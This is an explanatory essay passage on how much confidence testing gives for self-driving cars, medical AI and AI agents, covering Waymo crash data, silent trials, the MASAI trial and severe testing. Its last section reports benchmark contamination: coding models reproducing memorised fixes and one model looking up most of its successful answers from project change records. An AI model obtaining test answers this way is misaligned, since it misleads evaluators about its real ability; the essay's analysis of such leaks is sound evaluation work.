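Nearly all the risk in the later stages comes from the same 20% chance that the car is worse than the developer believes, so the stages are not independent 10% risks. Dividing the driving into stages doesn't change that chance. It limits how many cars are on the road when a bad design has its first accident, so a developer with only nine cars can recall them all that evening.

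### Where the prior comes from

Since so much depends on P, an evaluator needs a way to estimate it, and Rushby and colleagues suggest two. She could ask certifiers to imagine 100 software systems that had met a given set of aviation objectives, and to say how many would ever fail because of flawed requirements. Or she could count how many such systems in service have never failed for that reason. Both methods have weaknesses, and they propose them as experiments still to be done. Their account of certification is a hypothesis that fits current practice. They wanted to find out whether the numbers support it and whether certifiers recognise the reasoning as their own.

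Past software failures are a reason not to set P too high. Bishop and colleagues mention the early Space Shuttle software, which had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket. Expert teams had developed and checked both systems at great expense.

Even a small doubt about a system's claimed failure rate can account for most of the risk. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider assessors who are 99% confident that a system fails at most once in a billion uses, and certain that it fails at most once in 1,000 even if that claim is wrong. The probability of an accident on the next use could then be as high as one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed rate, and almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Claiming a failure rate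 of one in a trillion would barely change this figure, whereas halving the doubt would halve it.

Evaluators can reasonably believe that some systems have a high probability of containing no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues make this claim for vehicles in mines and factories that have a simple safety monitor, which brakes when the vehicle approaches an obstacle too fast. They don't extend it to cars on public roads, where hazards are harder to detect and braking at every possible hazard would make trips too slow.

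A road-car developer can fall back on the weaker claim of the nine-car example, that the failure rate is probably below some small figure. But this claim limits later confidence. If the figure is one failure in 1,000 uses, the cautious prediction will still be based on that rate even after a billion uses without an accident. To raise that limit, the developer needs other evidence alongside the driving, such as further simulation or proofs that the software has particular safety properties. The X-ray software is in the same position. If it only just meets the hospital's target, it will probably miss an urgent case within the first few thousand, so a prediction of no misses is useful only for its first weeks.

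The calculation also assumes that the future resembles the past. This may hold for a mine truck, which can run for years without any change to the truck or the mine. But developers of road cars update their software often, and after each update it is unclear how much of the old record still counts. Nine test cars can't sample all the streets where a later fleet will drive, and a summer of driving is poor evidence about winter. The formula also treats accidents on different trips as independent, which Bishop and colleagues consider a tolerable approximation while accidents are rare.

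### The first accident

The simple form of the argument fails after a single accident, because a system without a dangerous fault could not have caused it. Rejecting the argument is reasonable early in testing, because a car that meets a target of one accident in 100 million kilometres has only a one in 1,000 chance of an accident in its first 100,000 kilometres.

Later, an accident is harder to interpret. By 10 million kilometres, a car whose accident rate is exactly on target has a 10% chance of having had one, and a car with ten times that rate has a 63% chance. An accident might therefore mean that the car is unacceptable, or that an acceptable car was unlucky, and Bishop and colleagues say their method can't yet distinguish the two. Until a fleet has driven many times 100 million kilometres, it will have had too few accidents for ordinary statistics to give the rate directly.

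### Deploying before the evidence is complete

Koopman and Wagner (2020) address the same circular problem in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*. Only large-scale use can show whether self-driving cars are safe enough, but developers need to know this before they can justify large-scale use with high confidence. Koopman and Wagner imagine a generous test programme of ten billion simulated miles, 100 million miles of recorded driving to feed the simulations, and 10 million miles of road tests to check them.

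Even this programme would miss some rare events. A kind of event that happens once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of not appearing in the recorded driving and a 90% chance of not appearing in the road tests. There may also be many kinds of rare event. If there were a thousand kinds, each occurring once in ten billion miles, a fleet would encounter one of them every ten million miles on average.

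Koopman and Wagner propose that developers deploy a self-driving car once a practicable amount of evidence supports a reasonable expectation that it is safe enough, even though much uncertainty remains. In exchange, developers take on stricter duties after deployment. They must monitor the fleet, investigate every incident, including near misses, and correct the causes without waiting for a pattern of crashes. Near misses are usually much more common than crashes, so studying them can build confidence sooner. Under the proposal, developers must also follow established engineering standards and maintain a strong safety culture, and they may not set low goals at the outset on the grounds that updates will fix the bugs.

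Unlike the confidence horizon, the proposal doesn't give the number of cars a developer may add after a good month. However, near misses are hard to include when calculating a horizon. An evaluator who leaves them out wastes information, but if she counts them as accidents, the argument fails at the first one. A developer could reasonably use both approaches. The harder problem with Koopman and Wagner's approach is that part of the case for deployment is a promise about future conduct, which nobody can inspect when making the decision.

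When self-driving cars are tested on public roads, pedestrians and other drivers share the risk without having agreed to take part. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, describes two crashes. In 2018 an Uber development vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian. Later, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The crashes damaged public confidence and ended both companies' self-driving programmes.

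The usual reply is that delay also leads to deaths, because human drivers continue to kill people. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, makes this case on its safety page, citing a RAND study in which deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. But Koopman and Wagner note that in RAND's model, the car's safety is known perfectly at deployment. A developer without that knowledge may be deploying a car that is more dangerous than a human driver. The RAND result is therefore a good reason to deploy a car known to be slightly safer than human drivers, but a much weaker reason to deploy one to find out whether it is safer.

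Developers can limit the risk they take at each stage. *An Accelerated Approach to Safely and Efficiently Test Pre-Production Autonomous Vehicles* (Arief, Glynn and Zhao, 2018) proposes estimating the risk for each combination of route and time of day. The car may drive only those combinations for which a weighted sum of the estimated risk and the remaining estimation error stays below a fixed limit. As the error falls, riskier combinations become available, and from those the developer picks the one it is likely to learn the most from.

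In simulations built from a month of recorded driving, this method of choosing routes reached the required accuracy within 100 drives, the minimum the researchers had set, while choosing routes at random took 564. The simulations assumed a car at least as good as the recorded drivers, so they are evidence about the method, not about any car. Arief and colleagues also warn of "local confidence", meaning that results from the selected routes may not hold elsewhere.

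### Waymo's record

Waymo has expanded in stages, opening a public service in Phoenix in 2020 and adding San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Teoh and colleagues report that its yearly driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. In Los Angeles it grew 36-fold in a single year, from 140,000 miles to 5.03 million. For a step that large, a clean record in Los Angeles alone would have added almost no confidence, since an evaluator would have had to be 94% confident already to reach 95%. Across all its cities, Waymo drove nearly four times as many miles in 2024 as in all previous years combined. That is a more cautious step, provided that miles in Phoenix count as evidence about Los Angeles.

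Waymo says it uses a safety case to decide whether each release is ready, and later uses the crash record to check that process. This procedure differs from the formula, but analysis and driving play much the same roles in both, with analysis providing the prior and driving providing the record.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up from 127 million nine months earlier (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2025). Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers on the same kinds of streets in the same areas. The approximate counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes.

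| Outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

For injuries of all kinds, these numbers are large enough that chance can't explain the difference. Three serious crashes is a small count, but even the upper end of its 95% interval, about nine, is far below 58. Counts for single cities can be too small to rule out chance. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, and about 15% of the time they would have had none by luck alone.

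An earlier peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo, covering 56.7 million miles, found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Teoh and colleagues provide a more independent check, though their paper is still a preprint and relies on Waymo's mileage data. They read individual incident reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%.

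The result is based on about 64 crashes and varies between cities. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, and a 4% increase in Austin, where the sample was small.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics object to comparing Waymo's cars with average human driving, which includes old cars and distracted drivers. They argue that Waymo's advantage may largely reflect automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, carried out with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. This suggests that better equipment in newer cars explains little of the gap, although Waymo took part in that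 study too.

Koopman, also in Infobae, complains that totals on a company's safety page can work as publicity and play down unusual cases. The totals do hide some differences that matter for the next stage, because they combine all of Waymo's software versions and cover only surface streets in cities without much snow. Waymo says its freeway mileage is still limited, so on freeways it is at a much earlier stage than 271 million miles suggests.

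Waymo has not yet driven far enough to show whether its cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers. The company says it can't yet detect a difference in fatal crashes, and it reports them only together with serious injuries. At the national rate behind the 275-million-mile estimate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. If Waymo's cars were involved in deaths at half that rate, the fleet would have to drive about 1.9 billion miles to have a four in five chance of demonstrating any reduction at 95% confidence. Reaching that total would take another eight years at the mid-2026 pace of around 50 million miles a quarter.

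## Whether the tests resemble real use

Waymo's record is long, but it is weak evidence about driving in a blizzard. Rules such as 3/n assume that the tests contain the same mix of cases as real use. If the mix differs, an evaluator can collect thousands of successes and still be badly wrong about how often the system will fail.

### When the mix of cases shifts

The operational profile is the mix of cases in real use. A set of tests also has a mix, even if nobody wrote it down. Suppose the hospital's physicist collects 3,000 urgent images from the daytime X-ray department, where nearly all patients can stand. Only 30 of the images (1%) are bedside X-rays of patients too ill to stand. The software flags all 3,000, so she can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 urgent cases in this mix.

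The hospital then installs the software in a unit where bedside images make up 20% of urgent cases. Only 30 of her tests are urgent bedside images. Software that missed 9.5% of urgent bedside images, but no other urgent cases, would have had a 5% chance of flagging all 30. In the new unit, it would miss 19 of every 1,000 urgent cases, which is 19 times the hospital's limit.

There is a general bound for this. For each kind of case, divide its share of real use by its share of the tests, and let r be the largest result. If the failure rate for each kind stays the same, then

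p in real use ≤ r × p in the tests

because no term in the sum of P(x) × F(x) can grow by more than a factor of r. Here r is 20, so a limit of one miss per 1,000 in the tests guarantees only a limit of 20 per 1,000 in the new unit. If the tests leave out some kind of case entirely, r is infinite and they set no limit at all. The bound describes the worst case, in which every failure falls on the kind of image that the tests neglected. That is less far-fetched than it sounds, since a developer who has few bedside images to test on probably had few to train on.

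The physicist can fix this without a larger test. For a month, she logs the images that reach the new unit, works out the proportions, and then draws 600 of her 3,000 test images from bedside patients. But this corrects only the mix of images. If the unit's portable machine takes blurrier pictures, the software may also miss more cases of every kind.

How common the disease is also matters. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) discusses models that look for structural heart disease in an ECG, a cheap recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors confirm the disease with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that costs 20 times as much. Developers can therefore check such a model only on patients who had both tests, and most of those patients had the scan because a doctor already suspected a problem.

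Suppose the model detects 80% of patients with the disease and wrongly flags 10% of those without it. If 30% of the patients sent for a scan have the disease, 77% of the model's flags are correct. If only 3% of all patients who get an ECG have it, 20% are correct. The model is the same in both groups, but it could do the most good in the second, by finding disease that nobody suspected.

### The order of medical evidence

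Medical researchers broadly agree on an order of testing. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a paper on choosing drugs for an irregular heartbeat, sets out six stages, from tests on past records to surveillance after deployment. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* explains that the later stages test for different failures than the earlier ones. For example, testing on ten million stored X-rays would not reveal that the hospital's network delivers one live image in fifty too late to be useful.

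| Stage | What good results can support | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Past records | The software separates sick from healthy patients in data like its own | Whether it works on other patients and machines |
| Records from other hospitals | It also works on patients and machines new to it | Whether live data arrive complete and on time |
| Silent trial | It is accurate on this hospital's incoming cases, and the number of alerts is manageable | What clinicians would do with the output |
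| Supervised live use | Staff can work with it, and no common, obvious harm appears | Whether patients do better than they would have without it |
| Randomised trial | Care with the software is better than care without it, or no worse | Rare harms, other settings and later versions |
| Surveillance | Performance holds up over time, and rare harms come to light | How patients would have fared without it |

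Developers often add extra cases of disease to their stored test sets because a random sample would contain few. In *High Time for Pathology AI*, Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) accept this as a way to measure how well a model distinguishes diseased from healthy cases, but warn that the share of its flags that are correct in such a set may not apply to routine practice.

The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-known case of a system that failed on records from elsewhere, missing two thirds of septic patients in a 2021 external validation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that its area under the curve in that validation was 0.63. This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would achieve 0.5. Because the measure compares one patient from each group, it doesn't depend on how common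 sepsis is, so a lower rate of sepsis can't explain the poor result.

This was a single study, and the model may have done better in other hospitals. But external validation needs only stored records, so the hospitals that used the model could have run the same check before switching it on.

### Silent trials

A silent trial tests a model on the cases that actually arrive, in their actual proportions. Joshi and colleagues mention one for a model that predicted which infants had a blocked kidney. The model did worse than it had in development because the infants' ages, the proportion of left and right kidneys and the image format differed from those in the development data. No infant's treatment depended on the model during the trial. Joshi and colleagues add that comparing the trial patients with the development patients beforehand could have saved time and money.

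The evaluator also needs to know the right answer in each case, which is easy for some predictions. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, researchers at a children's hospital ran a model silently for six months to predict, at each of 1,052 admissions, how long the child would stay. The hospital learned the true length of every stay without extra work. For an X-ray, a radiologist has to establish the answer, and a missed cancer may not be found for years.

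Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) had to work around this problem in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. In June and July 2024, seven NHS trusts in Greater Manchester silently ran a commercial system on 13,802 consecutive chest X-rays requested by family doctors. The system reports whether each of 124 findings is present, and the trusts had to choose which findings should move an X-ray up the queue.

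Only about 138 of these patients were likely to have a lung cancer visible on the X-ray, and nobody yet knew which ones. The researchers therefore measured missed cancers on a second, older set of X-rays from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer, and compared three settings.

| Findings that move an X-ray up the queue | Known cancers flagged | Share of family doctors' X-rays flagged |
|---|---|---|
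| 18 with a strong statistical link to cancer | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32 chosen by a group of clinicians | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| All 41 first rated as high priority | 97.3% | 37.9% |

The clinicians' setting flags 65 more of the known cancers than the narrowest setting and doubles the number of X-rays in the fast queue. The widest setting flags only 18 more than that and puts well over a third of all X-rays in the fast queue.

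The silent trial supplied only the last column. The other figures depend on the researchers' assumption that 1% of these patients had a visible cancer. They report that 99.95% of unflagged X-rays were free of lung cancer, but software that flagged nothing would score 99% under the same assumption. About 4.4% of the flagged patients would have cancer. That figure would be roughly 2.2% if the true prevalence were 0.5%, and 8.9% if it were 2%.

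The 95.9% also needs care because Bramley and colleagues left out cancers for which the original radiology report described no abnormality. It therefore measures how often the software flags a cancer when a radiologist has already noticed something, not whether the software catches what radiologists overlook. The clinicians also chose their 32 findings after looking at both sets of X-rays, so the setting may do slightly worse on new patients. Some of the paper's authors worked for the software's maker.

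The study is useful evidence for choosing a setting and forecasting the workload, and the trusts also used it to prepare a safety case. The software missed 41 in 1,000 of these cancers, so the hospital's limit of one miss in 1,000 is very demanding, although finding a tumour is a different task from finding a collapsed lung.

A hospital learns much less from many silent trials. Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues reviewed silent trials worldwide and found huge differences in method and no formal guidelines for running one. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) quotes her as saying that some trials used measures with no clinical value, while others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting.

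Researchers don't agree on a name for silent trials. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, list "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as alternatives. Some studies were also reported so unclearly that Ong, Taribagil and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, could not tell whether they had been silent trials.

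Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write the missing guidance on silent trials, wants the trials to become mandatory. The guidance should probably come first, because without a standard, a vendor could comply by running its software silently for two weeks and reporting overall accuracy.

### What clinicians do with the output

A silent trial is safe because nobody acts on the software's output, but for the same reason it can't show whether the software saves time or changes a decision. Software can do well on its own and still help its users little. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Those with it scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, which is the score a silent trial would have measured.

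Researchers can study the combination in a laboratory before they try it on patients. Yousef and colleagues cite an experiment in which three pathologists examined 167 slides for breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. Their average sensitivity, the share of diseased slides they identified, was 81% without AI and 93% with it, although with so few readers the difference could be due to chance. Time per slide fell from 129 seconds to 58. Yousef and colleagues note that this doesn't show patients would get their reports sooner, since reading slides is only part of the work.

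The software's accuracy becomes harder to measure once it is in use. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would develop sepsis without treatment. Doctors give antibiotics, which prevent 30 of those cases. The records then show 30 correct flags, although 60 were correct. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes feedback loops of this kind. It also notes that frequent agreement between clinicians and the software can indicate either appropriate reliance or over-reliance.

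Comparing patients before and after the software arrived doesn't isolate its effect either. If waits for urgent X-rays fall in April, the cause may be the software or the end of the flu season. Random assignment deals with this because the only systematic difference between the two groups is whether their clinicians had the software.

### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a complete procedure for reading mammograms, the X-rays used in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

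The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. Counting them takes years, but they are the closest measure of the cancers that screening misses. *The Lancet* published the final results in 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates below come from an earlier analysis of the same women, which Sánchez summarises.

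| Outcome | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The reading workload fell by 44%. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept AI support only if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. They found 12% fewer, with a 95% interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the system narrowly passed. The two groups had only about 82 and 93 interval cancers, too few to show that AI support reduces them.

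The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of that number and the number of interval cancers. It would therefore rise if the software helped radiologists find more tumours that would never have harmed anyone, even though no woman would benefit. None of the trial's three analyses measured such overdiagnosis, or deaths from breast cancer. The evidence best supports the more modest but still valuable conclusion that radiologists in this screening programme could nearly halve their reading without a large rise in missed cancers.

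### How far most products get

Few products have evidence of this quality. Ong and colleagues examined 36 AI products that regulators in Europe, Australia or the United States had approved for analysing images of the eye, most of them to detect eye disease caused by diabetes. They found 131 published studies of these products. The software affected patients' care in only 11 of the studies, which covered seven products, and only one was a randomised trial.

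The highest stage reached varies widely between products. LumineticsCore had the randomised trial, SELENA+ and Medios AI had reached a silent trial, and OphtAI had only studies of past records. Seven of the 36 had no published evidence at all. Regulators may have seen more evidence, because among the authorities in the review only the American one publishes summaries of the trials behind its approvals. A hospital considering a product without such a summary can't read that evidence. It may not even be able to match a published study to the product on sale, since only 27% of the studies clearly reported which version they had tested.

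Two of the products have been in use in the national screening programmes of Scotland and Portugal for more than a decade, but such experience seldom appears in journals. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases for empirical studies of what happens to medical AI after development. Only some of the 18 studies they included followed a system in live use.

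### Whether to wait for a randomised trial

Only a randomised trial would have shown that GPT-4 barely helped the physicians, or that one radiologist with software could safely replace two. Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found that 70 of 86 published trials reported a positive result on their main outcome. This record doesn't justify skipping future trials, because developers tend to run trials of products they expect to succeed, and disappointing results are less likely to be published.

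The cost and length of a trial, which are the usual objections to running one, depend heavily on the outcome it measures. Suppose the X-ray software cuts the average wait for an urgent image from 90 minutes to 60, with a standard deviation of 90 minutes. A trial would need about 280 urgent cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a hospital with four urgent cases a day would have them in ten weeks. It would need somewhat more cases in practice, because moving one image up the list moves others down, so the hospital would have to randomise whole days rather than patients. To detect a fall in deaths from 2% to 1.8%, the trial would need about 146,000 urgent cases, which would take the hospital a century to collect.

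Large trials can cost little per patient if they are built into routine care. The NHS is inviting nearly 700,000 women to join EDITH, a three-year trial of AI in breast screening at 30 sites. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* puts the cost at £10 million, or about £14 per woman. According to LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*, the researchers tested four AI systems for accuracy before the trial began, so they did not spend trial money on questions they could answer with a cheaper test.

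The more serious difficulty is that AI may improve faster than trials can test it. Joshi and colleagues doubt that even trials designed to adapt as results come in can keep up. MASAI took about five years from its first participant to its final result, and it used version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave that score to about 45% of interval cancers.

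A regulator considering version 2.1 therefore has a trial of its predecessor and a comparison on stored images. That may well be enough, because MASAI mainly tested an arrangement in which most mammograms are read by one radiologist and the riskiest by two. Software that ranks cancers at least as well should do no worse in that arrangement. This inference fails if radiologists respond differently to the new version, for example because it marks more areas on each image.

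Requiring a new trial for every update would make little sense. A trial is worth the wait when software removes a human check that used to catch mistakes, as in MASAI, and when thousands of hospitals may copy the result. For a tool that only reorders a list that a radiologist will read in full, a silent trial and a short randomised comparison of waiting times should usually be enough. Hospitals that don't want to delay can also switch the software on at different dates, in random order. All of them get it, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. Sánchez mentions a trial of this design in acute stroke care.

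### Agents that act over many steps

All these stages suit software that gives one answer per case, but an agent takes a long series of actions, each of which affects what happens next. The hospital might, for example, test an agent that arranges follow-up care by reading the notes, ordering scans, booking appointments and writing to the patient. If each task takes 50 steps and the agent has an independent 99% chance of getting each step right, it completes only about 61% of tasks without an error.

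The physicist should therefore count tasks rather than steps. If a log of 3,000 correct steps comes from 60 tasks, it supports, by the 3/n rule, a failure rate of no more than about one task in 20. Applying the rule to steps would make the failure rate appear to be below one in 1,000.

Silent trials also work much less well for agents. Suppose the agent would order a CT scan at its third step. Because the trial is silent, nobody performs the scan. The doctor orders a blood test instead, so the agent's next input is the result of a test it didn't order. The trial can test whether the agent chooses a sensible next step in situations that doctors have created, but in real use the agent will face situations it created itself, some through its own mistakes. Its operational profile therefore depends partly on its own behaviour, and two agents in the same hospital may face quite different cases.

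In a simulated hospital, the agent's orders have consequences, but the simulated patients may not behave like real ones. The other option is supervised live use, in which a clinician approves every action. Evaluators then have to be careful about what they count as a success, because each correction by the clinician returns the agent to a familiar situation. A completed task therefore shows what the agent and clinician can do together.

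It is safer to count every task that needed a correction as a failure. If 12 tasks in 200 needed one, the estimated failure rate without supervision is 6%, even if all 200 ended well. This estimate may be too high, because the agent might have fixed some of its mistakes without help, or too low, because the clinician might have approved some bad steps without noticing.

Yousef and colleagues say that evaluators should assess such systems for the specific workflow and degree of autonomy. Evidence from supervised use may therefore not apply once the hospital removes a layer of approval. The hospital can remove approval first for actions it can easily undo, such as provisional bookings, and keep it for drug orders until the agent has a record of completing whole tasks without correction.

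## Whether an unreliable system would have failed the tests

Suppose the physicist draws 500 urgent images in exactly the proportions of real use, and the X-ray software flags every one. She then learns that the vendor trained the software on those same 500 images. Software that had only memorised them would also have flagged them all, even if it missed many urgent cases in new patients. The perfect score is therefore almost no evidence that the software is reliable, even though the images matched real use.

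### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo built a theory of evidence around this problem. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) sets two conditions for a result to support a claim. The result must agree with the claim, and the test must have had a high probability of giving a worse result if the claim were false. When both conditions hold, the claim has passed a severe test.

Severity depends on the exact claim as well as on the test. If the 500 images are new to the software, and it misses one urgent case in 100, it would have had a 99.3% chance of missing at least one of them. The claim that it misses fewer than one in 100 has therefore passed a severe test. If it misses one in 1,000, the chance would have been only 39%, so missing none is weak evidence that the software meets the hospital's actual target.

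How someone chose the result matters too. Mayo compares a researcher who searches the data for a favourable pattern to a marksman who fires at a wall and then draws a target around the tightest cluster of holes. A developer who runs thirty benchmarks and publishes the best three does much the same.

### Where Mayo and the Bayesians part

Bayesians measure the strength of a result by its likelihood ratio, also called the Bayes factor. This is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if a rival claim is true. Software that never misses is certain to flag all 500 images. Software that misses one in 100 has a 0.66% chance of doing so, which makes the ratio 152. If both kinds of software had memorised the images, the ratio would be 1, and the result should not change anyone's confidence in either claim. The two accounts agree about both of these cases.

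Mayo and van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers disagree about which rivals to a claim a test has to rule out. In *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (2022), van Dongen and colleagues consider the claim that 90% of swans are white. Seeing one white swan settles the matter if the only rival is that all swans are black, but is almost uninformative if the rival is that fewer than 80% are white. They conclude that evaluators should judge a test against the most plausible specific rivals. Mayo replies that one white swan leaves open every percentage above zero, including 30%, and that a severe test must be able to expose all the ways the claim could be false.

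Mayo and standard Bayesians also disagree about whether the way a test was conducted still matters once the results are known. Mayo thinks it does, so a pass counts for less if the developer kept retesting until it got one. On the standard Bayesian view, the likelihoods contain all the evidence. Van Dongen and colleagues consider severity earlier, when researchers design the test. They favour tests that should produce an extreme ratio one way or the other, which requires claims that make precise predictions. A forecast of rain on the 3rd, 4th and 7th of the month is more likely to be wrong than a forecast of three rainy days, so it provides stronger support if it comes true. Mayo objects that this advice gives no way to discount a badly run test afterwards.

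A Bayesian ends with a probability that the software is reliable. Mayo instead reports how thoroughly the tests have probed that claim, which she considers different from its probability.

A medical director at a gate needs something like the Bayesian answer because she is deciding how much risk to accept. But Bayes' theorem can only weigh the possibilities she has listed. Mayo's calculations have a similar limit, since they assume a statistical model that someone must check separately. If the model assumes that the software fails as often in tests as in use, the calculation will not reveal that the software memorised the test. Asking, as Mayo does, how bad software could have passed is still a good way to find possibilities the director left out.

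### 500 passes and 94% confidence

Before the test, the physicist considers three possibilities:

- The software is reliable and practically never misses an urgent case (80%).
- It has an ordinary fault and misses one case in 100, in tests and in use alike (15%).
- It has a hidden fault. It passes every test of this kind but fails in use (5%).

After n passes, her confidence that the software is reliable is

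0.80 / (0.80 + 0.15 × 0.99^n + 0.05)

| Tests passed | Reliable | Ordinary fault | Hidden fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 88.4% | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| 500 | 94.0% | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| 5,000 | 94.1% | under 0.1% | 5.9% |

The first 500 passes almost rule out the ordinary fault. The next 4,500 add almost no evidence, because software with a hidden fault is as certain to pass them as reliable software is. The hidden fault becomes slightly more probable, because ruling out the ordinary fault raises the probability of both remaining possibilities.

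The likelihood ratio of 152 compared reliable software only with software that has the ordinary fault. When the comparison includes both faults, weighted by their prior probabilities, the ratio after 500 passes is 3.9, and further passes cannot raise it above 4. On a common scale that Mayo reproduces, a ratio above 100 is "extreme" evidence and one between 3 and 10 is "moderate".

The ceiling on the physicist's confidence depends on the 5% probability she gave the hidden fault. If she had given the fault 1% and reliable software 84%, her confidence would have levelled off at 98.8%. These tests cannot measure the probability of the fault, so she has to justify her figure for it by considering how such a fault could arise.

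### Leaked and over-used benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from 12 public software projects. The model receives a bug description and the unfixed code, and it passes if it writes a fix that satisfies tests it can't see. OpenAI released the set in 2024, and other developers adopted it as a standard measure of coding ability.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on that benchmark. OpenAI had one model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or details of the problem word for word. The problems come from public projects, and the models had evidently seen some of the answers in training.

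That doesn't show how much of a model's score comes from memory, but a second finding gives a better clue. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, so about 82 of the 500 problems may reject correct work. In one, the hidden tests require a function with a particular name that the description never mentions. Flaws like these make a good model look worse than it is, rather than hiding a model's faults. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning drew on the release notes of the finished software. Passing a test that an honest solver should fail is better evidence of a leak than of skill.

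OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, where the pass rate of frontier models on 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after a second audit led it to estimate that about 30% of the problems were broken. Many of the flaws cause tests to reject correct work, but some tests check too little and accept incomplete fixes. Human reviewers named insufficient checking as the main flaw in 9.4% of the problems, and an automated review did so in 4.1%.

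If 30% of the problems are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of the set must be passing broken problems that make up at least a tenth of it. Lax tests could explain nearly all of those passes by the reviewers' count, but less than half by the automated count. To pass the rest, the model would have to guess well or get the answers from somewhere else.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, a study by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had looked up 63% of its successful fixes. The model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor blocked access to the records of past changes and restricted internet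 access.

If those figures are right, the model had looked up answers worth about 55 percentage points, but its score fell by only 14 points without them. It could apparently have solved about three quarters of those problems by itself. Evaluators couldn't tell from the original score which problems it could solve without looking up the answers.

A benchmark can also become less informative even if its questions haven't leaked. If a developer tries twenty ways of training a model and keeps whichever scores best on one benchmark, part of the gain will be specific to that benchmark. The more often developers use a test to make such choices, the less reliably a high score predicts how the model will do on other tasks.

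### Exploited scoring

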